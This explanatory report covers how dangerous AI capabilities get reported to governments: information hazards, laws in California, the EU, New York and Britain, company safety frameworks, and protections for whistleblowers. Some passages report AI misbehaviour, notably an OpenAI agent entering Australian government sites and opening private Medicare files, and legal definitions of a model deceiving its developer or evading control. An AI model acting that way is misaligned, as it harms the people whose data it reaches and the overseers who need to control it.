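# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities to regulators without spreading hazardous detail

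## Why a report about a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anyone who finds such a capability has good reason to report it, because a government that learns of it early can prepare. But a report with enough detail to prove the finding in full may also show readers how to repeat it. Reporting procedures are meant to warn people who can act on the finding while keeping the instructive details from people who would misuse them. Much of the thinking behind these procedures comes from computer security and biology, where researchers faced the same problem earlier.

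### An invented case

Suppose a biologist works as a tester at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Six weeks before the planned release of a new model, she finds that it gives expert-level help with one step in making a biological agent, a step at which people without long laboratory training usually fail. She repeats the test and gets answers of the same quality. A colleague who grades the answers without knowing their origin thinks a specialist wrote them. By the end of the week she has transcripts of the answers, notes on how she got the model to produce them, a table of scores, and some knowledge of how the company trained the model.

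Her own company needs to know first, because it controls the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to propose an early-warning system for the United States, and lists what each recipient of a warning could do. The developer can restrict who uses the model, postpone its release, or guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A government can order tests of models of similar scale to learn whether the capability is widespread, press companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders more closely, and warn other governments. These recipients do not all need the same information. A DNA company needs to know what sort of order to look for, but it doesn't need the transcripts.

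Defenders also need time. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only if malicious actors do not yet know that it exists, or know but cannot access a model that has it. In the tester's case, the model would be released to the public in six weeks. Withholding it would not prevent access to the capability permanently. In a biological scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented for their proposal, forecasts suggest that many more developers could produce a similar model within six to twelve months. The warning therefore has to be sent quickly and to few people.

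### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper catalogues kinds of hazard but does not measure how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Three of these kinds matter most for a capability report.

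A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the code to a shop's burglar alarm, which anyone who has it can use without any skill or further thought. An idea hazard can arise without specifics. If word gets round that a popular bicycle lock can be opened without its key, a competent locksmith will probably work out how from that alone. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try, and to succeed. An attention hazard can arise even where everyone already has the facts. Any passer-by can see the back doors along a shopping street, but if a trader writes in the local newsletter urging the owner of number 14 to mend his, a burglar no longer has to search for a weak one. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must first choose among them, and a warning about the most potent one shortens the search.

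The tester's file contains all three hazards. The transcripts and her notes on method are data hazards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. Together, the transcripts and notes make up the operational detail, the part of a finding that would let a reader repeat it or use it to do harm. Removing that detail still leaves the idea that a general-purpose model can now stand in for an expert at this step. A single leaked sentence saying that one company's next model clears a particular hurdle in biology would show a malicious reader which model to wait for and where to start.

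It is hard to say how much danger that sentence adds. The general worry is already public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results of such tests, notes that many leading AI companies have committed to testing regularly for chemical and biological misuse. Readers therefore learn very little from the news that a company ran such a test, but they learn more if they are told which model did what.

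Secrecy can also draw attention. An adversary who notices an effort to hide something may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom gives the harmless example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book of the 1980s that became a bestseller after the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, tried to ban it. If the tester's company abruptly cancelled its release and refused to say why, outsiders would start guessing.

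### What biologists learned about hazardous information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied Bostrom's definition to a field with real cases and found that openness and secrecy could both backfire. Two of their examples are attention hazards involving states and armed groups. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and began its own programme. American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to do the same. Both examples are claims about the motives of secretive organisations, taken from other writers, so they show that a warning can inspire the threat it describes, but not how often this happens.

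Their advice on judging a single finding is more useful to the tester. A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of information. Each piece is less hazardous when more of the others remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece may well be the kind of practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. The hazard also depends on how many people might misuse the information and how skilled they are. A few sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easily found fact or will soon discover it, but a large number of unskilled people might not find it without help. Help from a widely available AI model matters mainly for the unskilled group.

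By these tests her finding looks serious, but she cannot finish the assessment alone. She knows about one step, and its importance depends on how hard the other steps still are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of the relevant data is classified, so some of the people who could tell her are in government. A finder often does not know how dangerous her own finding is, which is a reason to report it even if she is not asking anyone for permission or action. Lewis and colleagues advise caution in the meantime, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that this makes information that clarifies the hazard very valuable.

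It helps to decide early what to disclose. In September 2011, a Dutch virologist described experiments on a bird-flu virus at a conference in Malta. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one from a second laboratory, but his audience had already heard the gist. A loud dispute over whether to release something also draws attention to it. It is therefore better for an AI company to decide who may see what before testing starts, which is much easier than deciding just after a tester has brought in transcripts.

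### Four reasons for confidentiality

A capability report can be called "sensitive" for at least four reasons: keeping it confidential may protect public safety, trade secrets, the reporter's identity or the company's reputation. Each reason would mean removing different details from the tester's file and hiding them from different people.

Public safety, the reason considered so far, justifies removing the transcripts, the notes on method and the name of the step from copies for readers who do not need them, including most officials. It does not justify withholding these details from the few government biologists who must check the claim, or concealing when managers learned of the finding and what they did next.

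The tester's file may reveal trade secrets that would help a competitor, such as the model's design, its training data and the computing power used to build it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with differential disclosure, which means giving each recipient the parts of the information it needs. Other developers would read about the observed hazardous use but not about how the company built the model, while government would receive both.

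The third reason is that a report can endanger the person who makes it. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for cases where people's knowledge makes them a target, and an employee who reports over her managers' heads is in that position. Leaving her name off is not enough, because the date of the test session, a phrase from her notes, or the fact that only two people had access to the model that week could also identify her. The risk is that her employer, which already has every technical detail, will learn who she is, though it might be safe for a regulator to know.

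Concern for a company's reputation is a reason to leave its name out of a report and, taken far enough, to withhold the whole report. This reason is self-interested, but it has some merit. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found signs that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. A company that expects a public shaming may likewise write blander reports. Kolt and colleagues would let developers stay anonymous in the versions that go to competitors and outside experts, while government bodies with reliable security would still see the name. Reputation seems to justify no more secrecy than this, since a regulator can hardly act on a model without knowing whose it is.

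In practice, the reasons for withholding information overlap. A list of the biology papers in a model's training data is commercially valuable, and it might also help someone trying to build a similar capability. A more serious problem is that a company worried about embarrassment can cite public safety instead, and outsiders can't easily tell because the evidence is in the passages it withheld. Bostrom, who takes the hazards seriously, also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

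### Who reports, and by what path

The tester's finding could reach a government through three kinds of reporter. The first is the company, if she tells her managers and they pass it on. The company knows the most and can attach whatever the government asks for, but it also has the most to lose. O'Brien and colleagues describe companies' fears that recipients with poor security would leak trade secrets or damage their reputation. Kolt and colleagues add the risk of legal liability, and note that a duty to disclose test results might make some developers test less rigorously. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal assurances that a company's disclosure will not count against it.

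If the managers don't report the finding, she may go to the government herself as a whistleblower, an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. She understands the evidence as well as anyone, but the documents are not hers. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that many people who work for AI companies or test models for them had signed non-disclosure agreements.

An outside researcher might find the same capability after release, using only a user account. The researcher can see the model's answers but not its training, and cannot tell whether the company already knows about the capability. Publishing at once is easy for an outsider, and O'Brien and colleagues expect more researchers to do so when companies handle reports slowly or opaquely. Contracted evaluators fall between the employee and the outsider because they have privileged access to the model but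 a contract that limits what they may say.

A report goes through much the same steps whoever sends it. The finder records and checks the result, then someone writes it up and decides what to leave out. In the system that O'Brien and colleagues propose, the report then goes to a coordinator, a body that sorts reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the harm. Specialists confirm the finding, the defenders act on it, and the public hears afterwards. This order comes from coordinated disclosure in computer security, where the finder of a software flaw tells those who can repair it before telling everyone else. Each handover gives the hazardous passages to somebody new. Kolt and colleagues worry that reports could be intercepted on the way or misused by their intended recipients.

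### What withholding costs

Sending as little as possible can also cause problems, as one case in Lewis and colleagues shows. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases, and the journal agreed on the ground that no treatment existed. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed the discovery of a mistake. A commentator whom Lewis and colleagues quote accepted the duty to limit dangerous research but called it unethical to obstruct competitors for personal or commercial motives. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether information is being withheld for safety or to obstruct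 competitors.

AI testing already has a milder form of this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* finds that many of the reports companies publish about their models say too little about how they ran their tests, what they found, and how the results affected the company's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who use harmless substitute tasks, partly because conducting or publishing a realistic study might violate national security law or a weapons treaty. This leaves a gap in the evidence on how much AI adds to biological risk.

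If the tester's report said only that the model gives expert-level help with a step in making a biological agent, an official could not tell a grave finding from a false alarm. No one could later establish whether the company had understated the danger to keep its release date, either. According to Kolt and colleagues, one purpose of reporting is to let outsiders verify developers' safety claims.

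Withholding detail lowers the risk of misuse but also weakens scrutiny, though not always to the same degree. Details such as how many times the tester ran the test, who graded the answers and what they were compared with would help a sceptic without helping a poisoner. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop similarly suggested that the general structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its raw values, and less sensitive. How much a report can leave out depends on how much detail each reader needs.

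*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for withholding information, and warns that without one, an exception for hazardous information may become "a cover for selective opacity". A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would decide what a research group may withhold. It would then publish a short log entry listing the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the members who signed. The proposal suits a company or laboratory better than an employee acting alone, who cannot convene a committee or safely sign her name. But if the tester's company adopted it, a critic could dispute the decision to withhold her transcripts without reading them.

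## What AI companies must report to governments

Whether the tester's company must report her finding to a government depends mainly on whether the law counts it as an incident. Most reporting duties begin when something has gone wrong, and so far nothing has. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use terms from safety engineering to distinguish hazards from incidents. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself. Once the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard can lead to an incident, which is either actual harm or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under these definitions, a model that could help an amateur make a biological agent, but that only the company's own staff have used, is a hazard and not an incident.

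### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a general AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also play one of three parts in it:

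- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The tester's finding plausibly falls under the first of these, although the company's lawyers could dispute that. She tested one step, and the risk must be "material". The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The case would be even weaker if she had found that the model gives expert help to human hackers, because the law mentions cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful oversight.

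A catastrophic risk does not by itself oblige anyone to send a report. That duty arises from a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these events:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
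- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone has suffered harm. The tester's model gave dangerously good answers to her questions but deceived nobody, so her finding does not qualify, however alarming a government biologist might think it. Under the same wording, stealing the model's weights would not be a reportable incident until somebody was hurt.

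A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule does not apply in the tester's case, because it too requires a critical safety incident. A developer that learns more later may amend its report.

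The law's definition of an incident is narrower than the purpose the California Legislature gave for it. One of the law's findings is that timely reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The tester has found an emerging capability, but the definition mostly covers cases where a capability has already hurt someone. This narrow definition is easier to enforce than a vague one, because companies can tell fairly easily whether a person has died but could dispute for months whether a capability is dangerous. However, the state may first hear of a dangerous capability when it is too late to prepare.

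### How the finding could still reach the state

SB 53 has other provisions that could bring the tester's finding to officials, though none fits it well. The closest requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use* of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. The developer submits them in confidence.

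Internal use means use within the company, where a model might, for example, evade staff oversight while working on the company's own research. The tester is worried about what members of the public could do with the model after release. A company that assessed internal risks broadly might include her result, since an employee could misuse the model too, but a narrower assessment could leave it out. The timing is also poor, because if the last summary went out just before her test, the next would be due about three months later, some six weeks after the planned release.

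A large developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Officials would then learn of the finding from the company's website, at the same time as the public. They might learn very little, because the company is allowed to redact the report for reasons that include public safety. If the company took the most cautious course and cancelled the release, it would not have to publish this report.

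A company's own promises can matter more. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If the framework says the company will notify the government of certain test results, failing to do so breaks the law. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. After the tester's finding, managers would have little basis for claiming that their model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons.

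The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

The tester herself may also be able to go to the Attorney General under the law's protections for some employees. An outside researcher could use the state's public reporting channel, but that channel is also meant for critical safety incidents, and the office doesn't have to review what members of the public send. The state may therefore learn something about the finding in several ways, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee a prompt and confidential report of it.

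### Europe, New York and Washington

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Like California's law, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

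Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories report an incident within 2 to 15 days depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and deliver a final report within 60 days after that. They must also watch for incidents that others notice, by following the press and research papers and by giving users and outsiders a clear way to report.

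Another part of the Code fits the tester's case better. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model, including the results of their risk assessments, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. Her finding belongs in that report even if no one has been harmed, and the report goes to a regulator instead of onto a public website. But it could arrive as late as release day, which would leave the AI Office no time to warn anyone beforehand.

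New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter deadline than California's 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. As in California, though, an incident triggers the duty to report.

No federal reporting system generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discover it, according to an explainer the broadcaster CNA published on 16 September 2026. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, but neither rule covers a test result. CNA says a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it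 publicly if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

Congress was then considering a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The tester's model did not evade oversight, so whether the bill would cover it depends on what the drafters mean by "behaviour". Another proposal before Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

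Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had mandatory incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which is a different concern from a model's hidden abilities.

### The Medicare portal

When no law sets a deadline, a government can wait months to learn of an incident, as a case from Australia suggests. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was collecting Australian public health data. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes how it entered three government websites and opened private files containing general data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as well as public information. OpenAI did not detect this until August, and told the government in September by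 emailing a low-level public inbox. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the *Guardian*, puts the notice in mid-September.

The damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. The delay was long and had two parts with different causes. For roughly two months, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A deadline like California's runs from the day of discovery, so it would not have shortened this period, and only better monitoring could have.

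If the notice came in mid-September, OpenAI then knew about the event for two to six weeks before the government did. The company may have spent some of that time working out what had happened. A 72-hour limit would still have brought a first notice much sooner, with details to follow, but only if the rule covered the event. SB 53 probably would not have covered it, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI's own monitoring. According to HeadTopics, the agent's access also did not break any Australian law then in force.

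One case cannot show how companies usually behave, but this one suggests that goodwill is a weak substitute for a reporting deadline, since the company had a real event to report and an obvious victim to notify. The tester's managers would have neither, and they would want to keep their release date.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to Australian members of parliament. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they support mandatory reporting of incidents involving AI agents, according to a Romanian news article, *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require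 AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It mentions misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents but does not limit the reporting to them, so the reporting could also cover dangerous capabilities found in testing.

The review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although some headlines made it sound like a law. Officials still have to set the reporting deadline. HeadTopics adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim's study of nine safety-critical industries helps explain why a government would offer this protection. Reporting systems can be designed to help everyone learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible for them,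 but few do both, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to report.

### The British proposals

Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires companies to report anything to it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The committee values the institute's work but notes that it depends on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or let the institute see new models before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

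According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that reporting arrangements are fragmented. It sees the lack of reporting on near misses as part of the problem and wants ministers to make reporting mandatory through a bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to handle enforcement, with the power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

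Including near misses would make the reporting duty much broader than California's. It would cover an agent that broke into a hospital network and left without doing damage. It still might not cover the tester's finding, because an unreleased model that answers a question in a test has not come close to harming anyone. The committee also proposes that developers of high-risk systems undergo independently scrutinised safety assessments before deployment, and again whenever a system's capabilities change materially. If Parliament adopted these two proposals, a regulator could learn of the tester's finding before release, even if nobody classed it as an incident.

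The government has not gone that far. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* summarises Prime Minister Andy Burnham's remarks to MPs on 30 November, in which he called for an international agreement on AI safety. Under one of its principles, developers would be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Openness about known risks would include the tester's finding. For now, the proposal is a negotiating aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

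### What companies promise

Because the law mostly requires reports after incidents, a government may be most likely to learn of a capability early through a company's own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute collected the relevant wording from leading developers' frameworks as of November 2025. Anthropic's policy promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 Standard, its baseline set of safeguards. This promise depends on what the model can do rather than on whether it has caused harm, so it could cover the tester's finding. The policy didn't specify how soon Anthropic would give notice or how much detail it would include.

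Google DeepMind's wording was more guarded. If a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company would "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities where this would help to make frontier AI safer. The company decides whether each of these conditions is met. If the tester's employer had the same policy, it could add a filter that blocks questions about the hazardous step, judge the risk mitigated, and tell no one. Even if the filter worked, officials would not know that such a model existed or that its safety depended on a filter.

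The institute found no commitment by OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify governments. In response to the institute's survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had points of contact in government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That is more specific than anything the American companies had published, but it is Z.ai's own account.

Independent graders have given the companies' safety frameworks low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain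 the low scores. The scores cover risk management in general, not reporting to governments specifically. They are also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

The study found that most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions, which makes it difficult to establish later whether a company kept its commitments. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but a company that only said it aimed to share information has hardly broken its framework if it doesn't share it. The threat of a penalty may even encourage vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened between versions without clear justification.

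### Reporting before a threshold

Promises based on capability are also limited because they take effect only when a model crosses a threshold. The tester found that the model gave expert-level help with one step. If her company's threshold is help with making a weapon from start to finish, managers could honestly conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that companies report sooner. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and related dangers, uses "precursory capabilities" for the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something seriously harmful. Apollo would arrange these skills on a scale from basic abilities up to the "red lines" that no model should cross. A developer would report each skill to a government AI institute, or to the EU's AI Office, as soon as it discovered the skill and before deployment. The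 closer a skill was to a red line, the more strictly the recipient would guard the information, classifying it if necessary. Institutes would also alert one another, provided that the recipient could keep the information secure.

The main advantage is time, because a government that hears of a model's progress in stages can prepare a response before the last stage. A common scale would also make reports from different companies comparable, so officials could notice if several developers reached the same point within a few months. However, no usable scale exists yet. Apollo's illustration covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and Apollo does not present the illustration as complete. For biology, experts would have to agree on the order of the skills, and many of the early ones, such as interpreting a laboratory protocol, are also ones that honest scientists want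 a model to have.

Another objection is that early reporting could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. A single new model might show dozens of precursor skills, and several companies release new models each year. Most of the reports would describe progress that never leads to harm. A small office could spend its time on these and overlook a serious one, and a company could hide a serious finding by sending it with many trivial ones.

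The objection is strongest if every early sign arrives as a separate, urgent report. Companies could use Apollo's scale to sort these signs. They could report skills close to a red line immediately and put those far from it in a periodic summary, like the ones California already requires from large developers on internal risks. Someone would still have to decide where "close" begins, and companies would be tempted to place their findings just below that point. But a mistake would do less harm than under a single threshold, because a finding wrongly placed below it would reach the government late instead of never. There would be a strong case for reporting the tester's result immediately.

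## Which routes the law protects for employees

If the tester's managers decide that nothing obliges them to report, she can go to the government herself, but her employer could fire her or sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by forbidding employers to punish workers who tell certain people about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. They usually don't protect workers who tell anyone else. The tester might be safe writing to California's Attorney General, for example, but lose her job for sending the same message to a friend at another AI company.

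The law limits how far hazardous information spreads by protecting disclosure to some recipients and not others, and no official has to read the information first. But this limit is crude, because American whistleblower laws mostly control who may receive a report, not how much operational detail it contains. An employee who sends officials every transcript may be as well protected as one who sends a single page.

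### California's law for staff who assess risk

When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it also added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. This section protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee of a frontier developer who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the tester's job is to find out whether a model could help cause such harm, so she very probably qualifies. She may take her concern to any of these recipients:

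- the Attorney General of California
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her at work
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The law does not name particular federal authorities, so an employee could choose an agency that employs biologists. The law's list of protected recipients omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports there. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to other state agencies, but an employee who writes directly to the Office of Emergency Services cannot count on this section of the law for protection.

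She must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the company has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The second ground matters because it applies even if the company has broken no law, which is probably the case here.

Her evidence seems good enough for a reasonable belief. She repeated the test, and a colleague graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The danger is fairly specific, since she can name the model, the step and the planned release date. It is harder to judge whether the danger is substantial, because she knows about only one step and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large disasters. She need not wait for the release, because the definition includes foreseeable risks from deploying a model. The company could reply that an unreleased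 model endangers nobody, or that it will add a filter before release, but she would have to show only that her belief was reasonable, not that it was correct.

California lets an employee report a danger well before it requires her company to do so. Section 1107.1 also protects reports about smaller models, because it covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, while SB 53's reporting duty applies only to models above its computing threshold.

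A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use it. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and on what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company need not share it with that person.

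With six weeks until release, the tester might get only one update from this process before the model goes out, and the directors might not hear of her report until afterwards. Anonymity would not help her much if only two people had access to the model that week. But Section 1107.1 doesn't require her to try the internal process first, so she could tell her manager and the Attorney General on the same day.

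### Contracts and retaliation

Her confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop her from making any of these reports, because Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making them. An earlier draft banned only rules, regulations and policies. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, wrote in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that the draft would probably not cover an agreement negotiated with one employee. The final wording closes that gap by adding contracts. LawAI also points out that even an unenforceable agreement can deter people, since few employees know how a court would rule. California now requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing every year.

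These protections can't stop a company from firing an employee, but they give her a claim in court, where the difficulty is usually proving why the company acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

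Section 1107.1 makes such cases easier for a covered employee to win. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

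A whistleblower could still lose a great deal while she pursues her claim. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns. It cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares or similar awards. Many AI workers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. Ganz and Koch want the law to state explicitly that compensation includes lost equity, and to let a dismissed whistleblower stay in the country until her claim is resolved.

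### Employees outside the risk team

An engineer who maintains the company's servers and finds the transcripts in a shared folder is not a covered employee, even if he fully understands them, because he is not responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. He would have to rely on section 1102.5, an older part of the Labor Code that covers employees in general. It protects those who report inside the company or to a government agency, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

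LawAI illustrates the limits of section 1102.5 with a case much like the tester's. Internal tests show that users could coax a model into giving extremely effective help with biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee wants to warn the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release breaks some law.

LawAI wrote this before California enacted SB 53, which added rules on false statements and safety frameworks that companies could violate. Section 1107.1 expressly states that other employees can still report such violations under section 1102.5. If the company announced on release day that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the engineer could report that statement. Six weeks earlier, he might have had nothing to report unless the company had already broken a promise in its framework, such as one to notify the government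 of certain results. His protection could therefore start only after the model was released.

The enacted law covers only employees, although the draft that LawAI examined covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. LawAI called that coverage "close to ideal" because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks. A freelance biologist who ran the same tests as the tester and got the same results would have no protection under section 1107.1.

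### Which documents she may hand over

The tester's file also contains her employer's trade secrets, and she could be sued or even criminally charged for disclosing them wrongfully. According to LawAI, a federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives her immunity if she discloses them in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

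California's section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation if she reports a serious danger that breaks no law, but because of the second condition, the federal immunity would not clearly cover any trade secrets in that report. She could argue that suing her over those secrets would be retaliation. That argument might work, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and relying on the argument would be a considerable risk.

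Separating the documents would be safer. Her first report to the Attorney General could include her account of the finding, the number of test runs, the scores and how her colleague graded the answers, since these would reveal little about how the company built its model. Her notes on the model's training are more likely to contain trade secrets and should stay out unless she suspects a violation and the notes help to show it. For example, if the company had falsely told the public that the model was harmless, she could disclose secrets that helped an official investigate that statement, provided she did so in confidence.

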